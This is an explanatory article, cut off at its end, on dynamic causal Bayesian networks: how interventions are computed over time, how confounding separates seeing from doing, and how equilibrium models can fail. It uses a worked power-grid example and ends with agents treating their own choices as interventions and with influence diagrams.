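# Dynamic causal Bayesian networks as models of what an agent's actions will cause

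## Causal graphs, interventions and time

A dynamic causal Bayesian network is a mathematical model of a system that changes over time. It consists of a graph of variables, repeated at each time step, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect, and a table of probabilities for each variable. It is suited to agents, meaning anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot, or a program that runs a power grid. Before acting, an agent has to predict what its action will cause. Records of what usually follows an action are a poor guide, because they mix the effects of past actions with the reasons people had for taking them. A causal model separates the two, and a dynamic one also tracks how long effects last and what they cause later.

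### Bayesian networks, plain and causal

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability table given its parents. The parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow pointing straight at it, and "without cycles" means that nobody who follows the arrows ever gets back to the start. The table lists, for every combination of values the parents can take, how probable each value of the variable is. To get the probability of a complete state of affairs, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

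P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. This product is the factorisation of the distribution.

A small electricity grid, with invented numbers, serves as an example. Each day is hot or mild, and the grid may overload. Operators sometimes take a transmission line out of service for maintenance, mostly on mild days, when demand is low. The causal graph has an arrow from weather to line, because the operators look at the forecast. It also has an arrow from weather to overload, because heat raises demand, and one from line to overload, because the remaining lines have to carry more when a line is out.

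| Weather | Probability | Line out | Overload if line out | Overload if line in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mild | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A hot day with the line out and an overload has probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018, or about one day in 56. Every pair of variables in this network is joined by an arrow, so the factorisation doesn't reduce the number of probabilities that must be specified. In larger networks most pairs have no arrow between them, and each missing arrow represents an independence and makes a probability table smaller.

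The reasons just given for the arrows are causal, but a plain Bayesian network does not need causal arrows. Any distribution over more than one variable has several valid Bayesian networks, as *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) points out. If the first arrow is reversed, so that it runs from line to weather, the line has no parents (it is out on 38% of days) and the weather depends on the line (it is hot on 7.9% of days with the line out and on 43.5% of days with it in). Apart from rounding, the new tables give the same probabilities for all eight combinations, so no quantity of daily records could distinguish the two graphs.

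A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose arrows represent causal relationships, so one can also use it to work out what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* defines an arrow from A to B to mean that intervening on A can be expected to affect B, while intervening on B will not affect A. Only the original grid graph meets this condition, because forecasts affect where maintenance crews go, but moving the crews does not change the weather. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that data can test whether a factorisation fits, but one that fits may not remain valid once somebody takes control of a variable.

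### The rule for an intervention

Judea Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, writes do(X=x) for the act of setting X to x by deliberate outside action. The rule for computing its effect is short. Delete the table of X, put the fixed value x in its place, and keep every other table as it was. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear and the arrows out of it stay. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) calls the result a truncated network, in which X has no parents and takes the value x with probability 1. The formula is the old product with one factor missing:

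P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X=x)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

Any outcome in which X has some other value gets probability zero. The rule applies to every variable in the graph, including ones the modeller never marked as possible actions.

Pearl justifies keeping the other tables on the grounds that each describes a separate mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its parents, and that an elementary action overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. This is an empirical claim, and it can be false. Suppose that an order to do maintenance in a heatwave also pulls away the crew that would have been cooling the transformers. The order then changes the overload table as well, and the calculation will be too optimistic until the model includes the crew.

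### Seeing and doing

A new operator checks the records to find out how risky maintenance is. The line was out on 38% of days (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5). It was out and an overload occurred on 5.3% of days (0.018 from hot days plus 0.035 from mild ones). Dividing 0.053 by 0.38 gives 14%, the ordinary conditional probability P(overload | line out). This is the right figure for someone who hears that the line is out and knows nothing else.

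Now the operator orders the line out of service regardless of the weather. The intervention do(line = out) deletes the table that made maintenance depend on the weather but leaves the weather's probabilities unchanged, so the chance of an overload is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. Repeating both calculations for a line in service completes the comparison.

| | Overload, from the records | Overload, by intervention |
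| --- | --- | --- |
| Line out | 14% | 25% |
| Line in | 9.8% | 7.4% |

The gap comes from the weather. Operators sensibly avoided the heat, so only 7.9% of past maintenance days were hot, and the 14% reflects mild days almost entirely. Maintenance ordered without regard to the weather would fall on a hot day 30% of the time. The bias runs the other way for days without maintenance. Of those, 43.5% were hot, so the records make a line in service look more dangerous than it is. In the records, taking the line out seems to add about 4 percentage points of risk, but it actually adds 17.6. An agent that learned from the records alone would underestimate the added risk more than fourfold.

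Pearl also gives the rule as a correction to ordinary probabilities, which divides the joint probability of each outcome by the matching entry from the deleted table. The probability of a hot overload day becomes 0.018 / 0.1 = 0.18 and that of a mild one 0.035 / 0.5 = 0.07, which again add up to 0.25. The division multiplies the weight of the rare hot maintenance days by ten and that of the common mild ones by two, which undoes the operators' selection.

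The two operations treat the common cause differently. Seeing the line out is evidence about the weather and lowers the probability of heat from 30% to 7.9%, whereas putting the line out gives no information about the weather. Pearl's example is a barometer, whose reading is informative about a coming storm when someone observes it but not when someone has forced the needle. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof for a minimal case, in which a common cause has one arrow to X and one to Y, with no arrow between X and Y. There, seeing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at its base rate. This difference between seeing and setting is called confounding. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defines the effect of T on Y as confounded whenever P(y | t) differs from P(y |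 do(T=t)).

The mismatch disappears when the agent knows the values of all the parents of X. Pearl shows that it then makes no difference whether X took its value naturally or by intervention. For example, an operator who has checked that today is hot can read the 60% from the records of hot maintenance days. The mismatch arises when the agent does not know what the people in the records knew.

The reversed graph from earlier, with its arrow from line to weather, gives the wrong answer here. Applying the rule for do(line = out) leaves its reversed weather table in place, with heat at 7.9%. This wrongly implies that sending out a crew cools the air, and the answer comes out at 14%. Both graphs fit the records perfectly, but the reversed one is useless for deciding what to do.

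There is some disagreement about whether the do-operator adds anything to probability theory. Pearl holds that actions are foreign to it, because a probability distribution determines how to update on any observation but not how the variables would respond to an outside action. Yet in the same paper he shows that interventions can be represented by giving each variable an extra parent, a switch that is either idle or set to do(x). Ordinary conditioning on the switch then gives the effect of the action. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* argues that ordinary probabilistic tools are enough, as long as the model covers the world after the intervention as well as the observed one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both require an assumption about which conditional probability tables the action leaves unchanged, and the observed distribution does not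 supply that assumption.

### Time slices and feedback loops

To model the grid over more than one day, we copy its variables once for each day. All the variables at one time step form a time slice. Arrows can run within a slice, like the three above, or from one slice to the next, as when a hot Monday makes a hot Tuesday more likely. The full graph, with all its copies, is called the unrolled graph. Older models of sequences, such as hidden Markov models, put the whole hidden state of the system into a single variable. In *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Murphy (2002) writes that the key generalisation is to represent that state by a set of variables, so that a graph can record the independences among them.

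A dynamic causal Bayesian network is a causal Bayesian network whose variables repeat at each time step, with arrows within a step and from one step to the next. If the arrows represent only statistical dependence, the model is a dynamic Bayesian network. Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà (2016), in *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks*, call the causal version a "dynamic causal network" and also allow arrows that skip steps. They give a compact notation that shows each variable once. An unlabelled arrow acts within a time step, and an arrow labelled "+1" acts on the next step. The unlabelled arrows alone must not form a cycle, but the labelled arrows have no such restriction.

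The running example is a pair of roads between two cities. Weather affects the traffic on both roads, traffic determines the day's average delay, and today's delay influences which road drivers choose tomorrow. Traffic and delay therefore affect each other, so the compact graph contains a loop.

A power grid can also contain a cycle. Suppose that an overload damages equipment, and that crews take the line out the next day to repair it. A missing line causes overloads, which in turn cause a missing line. In a graph without time, the factorisation breaks down because looking up the line's entry in its probability table requires the value of the overload, and vice versa. If each day has its own variables, the arrows run from the line on Monday to the overload on Monday, then to the line on Tuesday and the overload on Tuesday. No path leads back to Monday, so every entry can be looked up in order.

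*One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial, gives the names used in the literature for three kinds of causal graph. The full graph shows every variable at every moment. A window graph includes only enough time points to show each arrow with its delay, and it describes the whole process if the process is stationary (its rules do not change). A summary graph leaves out time and shows only which variables affect which. Summary graphs can have cycles and the other two cannot, so a loop in a published causal diagram may appear only because the diagram omits the delays. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that, because causation does not run backwards in time, the ban on cycles restricts only the arrows within a single time step.

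Interventions carry over to the unrolled graph, where each one applies only to the time steps it targets. If the operator orders the line out on Tuesday, the rule deletes only Tuesday's copy of the line's table, and the usual practice resumes on Wednesday. The effects can still last long after the intervention ends. Blondel and colleagues compare this to pushing the Earth away from the Sun for a while. When the pushing stops, the Earth moves according to the same laws as before, but starting from its new position.

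Spreading a causal loop over time removes the cycle only if the time steps are short enough. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) distinguishes two grounds for assuming that two variables form no cycle. Either the last moment of one always comes before the first moment of the other, which rules out a cycle, or the two overlap in time and the modeller must argue separately that influence does not run both ways. The second is the stronger assumption. If grid operators decide on maintenance at dawn and overloads come in the afternoon, "line out today" always precedes "overload today", and daily steps are enough. If an overload at noon can make a crew pull the line at two, influence can run both ways within a day, and the model needs hourly steps.

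Shortening the time step does not always remove feedback within a step. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) deals with materials under load, where damage reduces stress and stress drives damage. It allows feedback only if every loop includes at least one time lag, which works for the material's internal state. But forces across the whole loaded body have to balance at every instant, so damage alters stress, stress alters strain through that balance, and strain alters damage, all within one step. Using measured strain breaks the loop while the model is being fitted. This is not possible when predicting the effect of an intervention, so a numerical solver has to find values that satisfy all the equations together.

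### Where the parts came from

The treatment of time grew out of research on planning. In *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (1988), Dean and Kanazawa imagined a robot foreman in a factory that has to decide which truck to load first. Planning programs of the period mostly assumed that a fact stays true until something makes it false. Dean and Kanazawa gave the counterexample of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train and can be fairly sure it will be gone the next time he rides, though he has no idea what will have removed it. They therefore gave each fact a survivor function, which is the probability that the fact still holds after a given time. If the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, it is about 81% after an hour.

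They also had to deal with cycles. They wrote that forbidding all cycles among the causal rules would exclude most of the interesting theories, so they required only that the facts involved at any one instant form no cycle. This is close to the condition on unlabelled arrows above. A year later, in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) encoded their model as a probabilistic network.

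Dagum, Galper and Horvitz took a statistical approach in *Dynamic Network Models for Forecasting* (1992). To forecast sales of American cars in Japan, they had an expert draw a network of price, demand, supply and the health of the industry for one month, then add arrows from each month to the next. Events outside the model, such as a new trade policy or a president's blunder at a state dinner, keep changing the strength of these dependencies, so they re-estimated the probabilities as data came in and held the arrows fixed. Their networks produce forecasts but contain nothing that corresponds to do(price = x), so a manufacturer using them to predict the effect of a price cut must assume that past price cuts happened for reasons unrelated to demand.

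Pearl's calculus supplied the missing operation, although he credits Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines with the first graphical account of manipulation, in a 1993 book. With a causal graph, one specifies only an action's direct effect, and the remaining mechanisms determine its other effects. Pearl was arguing against the assumption, common in planning programs, that an action changes only what it is meant to change. His paper does not model time, but he notes that actions that destroy their own preconditions require networks indexed by time, and he refers the reader to Dean and Kanazawa.

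*Action Networks* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 1994) joined the two lines of work. The modeller draws one causal graph and marks some variables as controllable and some as persistent. Software then unfolds the graph over time and gives each controllable variable an extra parent, which has no effect unless somebody acts. Darwiche and Goldszmidt measured uncertainty in orders of magnitude of surprise rather than exact probabilities, but the structure is recognisably a dynamic causal network.

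They also found that the network has to carry hidden faults forward in time along with the visible state. Suppose a car starts with probability 0.9 when someone turns the key, and an arrow links the engine's state at each moment to its state at the next. After many failed attempts, the model still gives the next one a 0.9 chance of success. This is implausible, because whatever is stopping the engine (their example is a banana in the tailpipe) is presumably still there. Adding a dead battery as an explicit variable does not solve the problem, which returns if we suppose that the driver checked the battery each time.

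Two decades later, Blondel and colleagues extended the full do-calculus to networks that repeat over time. The do-calculus is Pearl's set of rules for turning statements about actions into statements about observations. In their example with two roads, they ask what the delay will be some days from now if the authorities limit the number of cars on one road today, which is the kind of question an agent would ask.

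## How the effects of an action are computed over time

If the graph and its tables are complete and correct, predicting the effects of an action takes only arithmetic. The product for an intervention, which leaves out the table of whatever the agent sets, now runs over every day of the forecast. For an action that sets X to x on day 0, a complete history of the system with X₀ = x has probability

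P(history | do(X₀=x)) = the product of P(value | values of its parents) over every variable on every day, except X₀

The probability of an event, such as an overload on day 3, is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that contain it. Working forward one day at a time gives this sum without listing the histories, and requires keeping only the information on which the next day depends.

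### The grid over a week

In the grid example, effects carry over from one day to the next through a variable for the equipment's condition, which is either intact or damaged. An overload damages intact equipment the next day with probability 0.5. Damaged equipment is still damaged a day later with probability 0.8, whether or not another overload occurs. Heat is independent from day to day, damage does not affect the load, and the equipment is intact on day 0. The operator is deciding whether to take the line out on day 0, and no maintenance follows in either case.

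With the line out, the probability that day 0 is hot, an overload occurs and damage follows is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. The same sequence starting with a mild day has probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035, so the chance of damage on day 1 is 0.125. With the line in, the corresponding chance is 0.03 + 0.007 = 0.037. Maintenance therefore raises the chance of damage by 0.088.

From then on both plans obey the same rule. Write d for the probability of damage today. Equipment is damaged tomorrow if it is damaged today and stays so, or if it is intact today and an overload damages it:

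d tomorrow = 0.8 × d + 0.037 × (1 − d) = 0.037 + 0.763 × d

Subtracting one plan's equation from the other's cancels the 0.037, so each day's gap is 0.763 times the previous day's. On day t the gap is therefore 0.088 × 0.763^(t−1).

| Day | Damage, line out on day 0 | Damage, line in | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 6.5% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 13.8% | 8.7% | 5.1 |
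| 5 | 14.6% | 11.6% | 3.0 |
| 7 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 1.7 |

The gap halves roughly every two and a half days. Summed over all future days, the gap is 0.088 / 0.237, or 0.37 extra days of damage for one day of maintenance.

The probability of damage keeps rising under both plans, towards 0.037 / 0.237 = 15.6%, while the effect of the maintenance shrinks. An operator who compared day 7 with day 0 would blame the maintenance for a rise of 15 percentage points in risk, although it caused 1.7 of them. For this reason, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) defines the effect at a given time as the expected difference between the process with the intervention and the same process without it, given everything that happened before the intervention began.

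### Why effects fade, persist or grow

The factor 0.763 is the probability that damaged equipment will be damaged tomorrow (0.8) minus the probability that intact equipment will be (0.037). It measures how much tomorrow's state depends on today's. Repairs and ordinary overloads both reduce it. Without repairs, the factor would be 0.963, and the two plans would still end in the same state, because equipment that escaped damage on day 0 would eventually be damaged by another overload. The effect lasts forever only if the damage is permanent and nothing else can cause it.

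An effect can also vanish because the modeller left out the arrow that should carry it. In one version of Darwiche and Goldszmidt's car network, the ignition's hidden condition carried over from one moment to the next, but the engine's state did not. Turning the key started the engine with probability 0.9, yet whether the engine was running a moment later did not depend on that turn of the key. They repaired the model by making the engine's present state depend on its previous one.

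The random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise, is the simplest process in which effects never fade. A push of one unit today shifts every later value by one unit. An effect grows only if the factor is above 1. The gap between two probabilities can't grow indefinitely, but the number of damaged components in a large grid can grow for a long time. Suppose 80% of damaged components remain damaged the next day, and each one shifts load onto its neighbours, damaging 0.3 others on average. The factor is then 1.1, and one extra failure becomes about two within a week. Growth stops only when few intact components are left. Where several variables influence one another, a matrix replaces the single factor. In a linear model, effects die out if all the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its basic patterns, are smaller than 1 in size. Beretta uses an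 equivalent form of this condition.

A continuing action has a different effect over time from a one-time action. If the operator takes the line out every day, the rule becomes d tomorrow = 0.125 + 0.675 × d, and the chance of damage approaches 38.5% instead of 15.6%. The effect grows from 8.8 percentage points to almost 23 and stays there.

### The matrix form

Blondel and colleagues express such forecasts with a transition matrix, T, which lists the probability of moving from each state of one time slice to each state of the next. Damage is the only variable in the grid that affects the following day, so a small matrix is enough:

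| | Intact today | Damaged today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact tomorrow | 0.963 | 0.2 |
| Damaged tomorrow | 0.037 | 0.8 |

Multiplying T by today's probabilities gives tomorrow's, and doing so n times gives those for n days ahead. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 0.763, the second of which is the factor found above. For a starting time s, an action at time x and a forecast for a later time y, the formula is

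P(slice y | do(X)) = T^(y − x − 1) × A × T^(x − 1 − s) × P(slice s)

It is read from right to left. Ordinary transitions apply up to the slice before the action. The changed transition A then covers two steps, from the slice before the action to the slice after it, and ordinary transitions apply again from there. In the grid, A consists of an ordinary step into day 0 and a changed step out of it, in which 0.125 replaces 0.037 and 0.875 replaces 0.963. If the equipment is intact on the day before the maintenance, A gives a 15% chance of damage on the day after. This is higher than the earlier 12.5% because an ordinary overload may already have damaged the equipment.

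T can be used again after the action because the state of a slice contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In an example from Blondel and colleagues, traffic controls from previous days are irrelevant to the forecast once today's delay is known. Similarly, the condition of equipment tomorrow depends on whether it is damaged today, not on how it was damaged. If a hidden confounder links one slice to the next, the state of a slice no longer contains everything relevant, and T may need to be replaced at every later step. T also needs a row for every combination of values in a slice, which makes it impractical for large models.

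The modeler chooses what counts as "ordinary". The T above applies when the line stays in. If the operators went back to their old habits, overloads would occur on 11.4% of days. The gap would then be multiplied by 0.743 each day, fading slightly faster because more equipment would be damaged under both plans.

### Which variables an action can reach

No action can change a variable from an earlier time slice. Summing the full product over the last variable in the unrolled graph removes that variable, because it has no children and so appears only in its own table, whose probabilities add up to 1. The next-to-last variable is then last and drops out in the same way. A variable that the agent set also drops out, since its fixed value has probability 1. By the time the sum has worked back to the time slices before the action, every table that the action altered is gone and the original ones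 remain. Blondel and colleagues give the example that traffic controls applied next week have no effect on this week's traffic. If drivers change their routes this week because they have heard about the controls, the cause is the announcement, and the model needs a variable for it.

An action can nevertheless change what later evidence implies about the past. Suppose an overload occurs on day 0. If the operator ordered the line out, the probability that the day was hot is 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%. If the operator ordered it to stay in, the probability is 0.06 / 0.074 = 81%, because an overload with all lines in service is harder to explain without heat. The order did not affect the weather in either case.

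The summing argument also applies within a slice and shows that an action can affect only its descendants, the variables reachable by following arrows forward from it. The number of "+1" labels along a path in the compact graph gives the delay. Maintenance can affect overload on the same day and damage on every day after that. It can't affect the weather. It also can't affect tomorrow's overload, because no arrow leads from damage back to the load. If damaged equipment made overloads more likely, the graph would have one extra arrow, and maintenance could affect every future overload.

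One action often has many descendants. Suppose that ordering the line out causes an overload with probability 0.25, and that an overload cuts power to a hospital with probability 0.1 and, independently, to a pumping station with probability 0.1. Each then has a 2.5% chance of losing power. The chance that both lose power is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25%, because both depend on the same overload. The calculation on the graph gives this joint probability automatically, whereas multiplying separate forecasts for the hospital and the pumping station would give 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. Further arrows can lead from the pumping station to water pressure and from there to fire services, with longer delays.

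A path shows that an effect is possible, but the effect may be zero. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, gives the example of an oven in a room with a thermostat. Turning on the oven may warm the room after five minutes but not after an hour, because by then the thermostat has compensated. The absence of a path is a stronger claim because it rules out any effect, whatever numbers the tables contain. In the two-road example, the model assumes that limiting the cars on one road affects traffic on the other only the next day, through the delays drivers experience. If drivers who are turned away take the other road the same day, the model is missing an arrow and its forecast for that day is wrong.

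### Plans and policies

For a sequence of actions, we delete one table for each action, in the slice where it takes place. We can delete the tables in any order because each intervention replaces a different variable's mechanism. Dash (2003) proves that the order doesn't matter for causal models generally in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*. The timing of the actions still matters, but the variables' time labels already record it. In matrix form, a plan uses a different matrix for each day on which the agent acts.

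The combined effect of two actions is not generally the sum of their separate effects. Maintenance on day 0 alone raises the chance of damage on day 2 by 6.7 percentage points, and maintenance on day 1 alone raises it by 8.5. Maintenance on both days raises it by 14.4, less than the sum of 15.2, because equipment that is already damaged can't be damaged again. In other systems the combined effect is larger than the sum, as when either of two lines can safely be out but not both. An agent that scores the steps of a plan one at a time will miss such interactions.

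A later action can also cancel the effect of an earlier one. If a crew replaces the equipment on day 2, the gap between the plans falls to zero and stays there. Every path from the maintenance to later days runs through damage on day 2, and the replacement sets that variable to "intact" under both plans.

Most agents choose their actions based on what they observe, and a policy is a rule for doing so. To evaluate a policy, we replace the action variable's table with the policy's own table instead of a constant. Beretta calls this a soft intervention if the new mechanism keeps at least one of the variable's old inputs, and a hard intervention if the new mechanism is a constant. For example, suppose the operator takes the line out on all mild days and no hot ones. The arrow from weather to line stays, and the chance of an overload is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13%. Doing the same amount of maintenance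 on a random 70% of days gives 19.7%.

A plan's actions can also depend on observations made along the way. If the operator does maintenance on days 0 and 1 whatever the weather, the probability of damage on day 2 is 20.9%. If the operator cancels the day 1 work whenever that day is hot, the probability is 15.7%. The operator can calculate this on day 0, before knowing the weather on day 1, because the model applies the rule to each possible observation and averages over the results.

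Under Beretta's definition, a new mechanism can drop inputs but not add any, so a rule that also depended on the state of the equipment would need a new arrow from damage to line. Such an arrow has to start from something the agent can know before deciding. A rule that depended on the same day's overload would create a cycle, because the overload depends on the line.

### Choosing the time step

A daily model determines a weekly one, since raising T to the seventh power gives the weekly matrix, but the weekly model contains less information. It would correctly show that maintenance on a Monday adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of damage the following Monday, but omit the 8.8-point increase on Tuesday. 80% of the extra days of damage that the maintenance causes come before the following Monday.

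Going from days to hours is harder, because the daily tables don't determine the hourly ones. Some assumptions may also fail, since heat may be roughly independent from one day to the next but certainly isn't from one hour to the next. Blondel and colleagues assume steps that are short compared with the time the system takes to change. If an influence takes several steps, they group consecutive steps into one larger slice, so that every arrow stays within a slice or leads to the next.

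The right causal graph can depend on the time scale. Dash gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. In the short run, deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, which increases the outflow. In the long run, the outflow must equal the inflow, so the inflow and the size of the drain together determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. The arrows between depth, pressure and outflow are therefore reversed in the long-run graph. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but eventually the outflow equals the inflow again and the water is shallower.

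Dash simulated the bathtub, took snapshots after different numbers of steps, and used a program to infer causal graphs from them. The theory predicts four graphs in turn, starting with one that has no arrows because no variable has yet had time to affect another. The program found all four in the predicted order, but it found none of them in snapshots taken between steps 20 and 750.

### Models of systems at equilibrium

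Many causal models describe systems at equilibrium, when their variables have stopped changing, because people often collect data after a system has settled. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) shows that these models can correctly predict the effects of interventions on a deterministic system if it settles into a unique stable state both before and after the intervention. Replacing one equilibrium equation with a constant then gives the new state. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions for doing something similar with processes subject to continuing noise. For linear systems, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) supports treating an equilibrium model as an exact summary of a process that settles quickly compared with its surroundings.

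In the grid, the long-run probability of damage is n / (0.2 + n), where n is the daily chance that intact equipment becomes damaged. With daily maintenance, n is 0.125 and the formula correctly gives 38.5%. But the formula contains no information about timing, so applying it to a single day of maintenance would predict a lasting rise of 23 percentage points, when the actual rise is 8.8 points and fades within weeks. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (2021) points out that many different dynamic systems have the same equilibrium equation, and that for some of them the equilibrium is unstable.

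Dash found that an equilibrium model can also be wrong about the final state, which is a more serious problem. His main example is a gas in a cylinder, under a movable piston with a weight on top. At equilibrium, the force on the underside of the piston equals the weight, this force determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the piston's height. Suppose somebody fixes the height with pins through the cylinder wall. The rule for interventions deletes the arrows into height and leaves the rest, so the model predicts that a heavier weight will still raise the pressure. In reality, the pins carry the weight, and the pressure depends only on the temperature and the fixed height.

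The equilibrium model is even more wrong about actions that set the force on the underside of the piston. If a platform pushes the piston up with a constant force greater than the weight, the piston accelerates out of the cylinder, and no new equilibrium exists. The model predicts that a larger force will mean higher pressure and a lower piston, so an agent that used it to lower the piston would get the opposite effect.

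A dynamic model of the same cylinder predicts both cases correctly. The forces determine the piston's acceleration, which changes its velocity and then its height. The height affects the pressure, which feeds back into the force. This loop, with the help of friction, normally brings the piston to rest, and fixing the force breaks the loop. Dash derives from this that a variable can settle only if a path of arrows leads from it back to its own highest-order rate of change, which here is the acceleration. An agent can check the graph for such a path before acting, although finding one does not guarantee stability.

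Dash also proves that if a variable directly influences its own rate of change, letting it settle and then intervening on another variable gives the same model as intervening first and letting it settle afterwards. The long-run formula worked for damage in the grid because damage is such a variable: its probability changes by 0.037 − 0.237 × d each day. The result doesn't cover the depth of the water in the bathtub, whose rate of change depends directly on the inflow and outflow and only indirectly on the depth.

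These failures seem to contradict the proofs that equilibrium models can work. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) traces the conflict to two meanings of "equilibration". Replacing an equation in the full set of equilibrium equations gives the right answer. Errors can arise when someone first turns those equations into a causal graph, which may assign them to different variables, and then intervenes on the graph. Even the equations don't work if the intervention leaves the system with no equilibrium to reach. In a chemical reaction that *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) analyses, holding one substance constant prevents the system from reaching equilibrium unless it is held at one particular level.

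Weinberger, by contrast, argues that the equilibrium model is correct for a piston that is free to move, and a second model for one held in place. The equilibrium model fails to predict what happens when somebody pins the piston, but he sees no reason to count only that failure as a defect, since the second model likewise fails to predict what happens when somebody releases it. This is a fair defence of equilibrium models as descriptions, but an agent may plan to pin the piston and release it later. Such a plan requires the dynamic model, from which both of the others can be derived.

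## Treating an agent's own choice as an intervention

The forecasts so far rest on the assumption that an operator's decision to take the line out has exactly the effect of do(line = out). But a program that runs the grid decides based on its sensors, memory and code, and any of these may also be linked to the outcome by a path that does not pass through the action. The do-operator removes the influence of these causes on the action in the model, but the real decision may still depend on them.

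### When an agent can condition on its own choice

Pearl's result about known parents covers the simplest case. If the program's choice depends only on the weather, and the program knows the weather, conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as intervening. More generally, the two calculations agree whenever the agent conditions on everything that influenced its choice, so that no unobserved variable affects both the choice and the outcome. The agent can ignore an influence that affects the outcome only through the action, such as a random number that breaks ties.

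*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) represents an agent and its environment as a causal network over time, in which each action depends only on the agent's memory. An agent that could condition on its entire memory would always meet the requirement for treating its own choice as an intervention, but most agents know much less than that about what causes their actions.

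The grid example illustrates what goes wrong. Suppose a transformer has a hidden fault on 10% of mild days. On those days, the probability of an overload is 0.55 with the line out and 0.11 with it in. On other mild days, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01. Averaged over all mild days, these give the 10% and 2% in the original table. The program's model has no variable for the fault, but a vibration sensor feeds into its scheduling code, which takes the line out on 95% of the faulty mild days and 45% of the others (still half of all mild days).

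| Calculation on a mild day | Overload, line out | Overload, line in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning on the choice | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| Intervening, ignoring the code's leaning | 10% | 2% |
| Intervening, knowing that the code leans towards maintenance | 14.5% | 2.9% |

Conditioning compares days on which the fault has probability 0.19 with days on which it has probability 0.01, and attributes the whole difference of 13.4 percentage points to maintenance. On an average mild day, maintenance adds 8 points. But if a program detects that its own code is leaning towards maintenance, the fault has probability 0.19 that day whatever the program goes on to do, and maintenance adds 11.6 points. An agent can therefore treat its choice as an intervention and still use its own inclinations as evidence.

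Finding out what drives an agent's choice can take an experiment. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze, where the type of floor always matched the side the pill was on. When the pill was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996. When they moved the pill independently of the floor, this probability fell to 0.536, because the floor type almost always determined which way the agent went. For an agent trained on all combinations of floor type and pill position, the probability stayed at 0.996. Assuming that the pill drove the first agent's choices would have meant conditioning on the wrong variable.

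### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision and utility nodes added. Utility nodes hold numbers that the agent wants to be large. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses. As Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define it, a decision node has no probability table, because the decision comes from outside the model. The agent ranks its actions by expected utility:

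EU(action, given what it knows) = the sum over outcomes of P(outcome | what it knows, action) × utility of the outcome

The formula conditions on the action without using a do-operator. It still gives the action's effect when the other arrows are causal, because the agent knows everything that influences its decision. Anyone who draws the diagram this way has already assumed that the choice is an intervention.

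Suppose an overload costs 100 units and a day of maintenance is worth 12.

| What the program knows | Expected utility, line out | Expected utility, line in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The day is mild | 12 − 10 = 2 | −2 |
| The day is hot | 12 − 60 = −48 | −20 |
| Nothing about the weather | 12 − 25 = −13 | −7.4 |

The best policy is to do maintenance on mild days only, which averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.6 a day. A program that can't see the forecast should leave the line in service, which averages −7.4, so the forecast is worth 2.8 units a day. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to observe a variable if observing it raises the expected utility the agent can achieve, and they give a test for this that uses only the graph. In their example, an app that recommends a calorie intake based on a step count gains nothing from also observing an estimate of walking distance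 calculated from the same steps.

Confounding can reverse the ranking of the two actions. If the program that has no weather data took its probabilities directly from the operators' records, it would calculate about −2 for taking the line out and −9.8 for leaving it in, so it would order maintenance.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents decisions over time by repeating a state, an action and a reward at each step. The result is a dynamic causal Bayesian network with decision and utility nodes. An agent that sees the current state and knows the transition probabilities needs no information links from the past. If it doesn't know the probabilities, the diagram needs an extra node for them and information links from earlier states and rewards, which are evidence about the probabilities.

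### Newcomb's problem

An agent must be able to choose one way or the other, but MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that its choice can still have causes and be predictable. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

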